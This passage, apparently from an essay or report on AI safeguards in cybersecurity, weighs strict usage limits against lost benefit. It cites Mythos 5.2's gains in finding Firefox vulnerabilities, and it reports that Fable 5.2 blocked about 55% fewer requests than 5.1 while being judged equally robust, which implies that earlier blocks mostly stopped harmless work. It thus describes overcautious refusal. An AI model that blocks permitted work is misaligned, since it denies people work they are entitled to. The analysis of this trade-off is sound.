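Stricter limits lose the most benefit when the model is most useful. Pogorelec quotes a Mozilla engineer who said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's vulnerability discovery metrics when scanning the Firefox browser. A rule that withheld the strongest models from all security work would have left some of those flaws for attackers to find. Anthropic tries to reduce this loss by giving approved organisations access to Mythos, which has looser safeguards than Fable.

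More precise enforcement can also let more harmless work through without loosening the limit. In early tests, Fable 5.2's safeguards blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1's, and Anthropic considers the two equally robust. If that is right, most of the extra blocks had stopped harmless work. A company that wants its agent to do more might check how much harmless work its enforcement blocks before it uses a record of trials without violations to justify loosening the limits.
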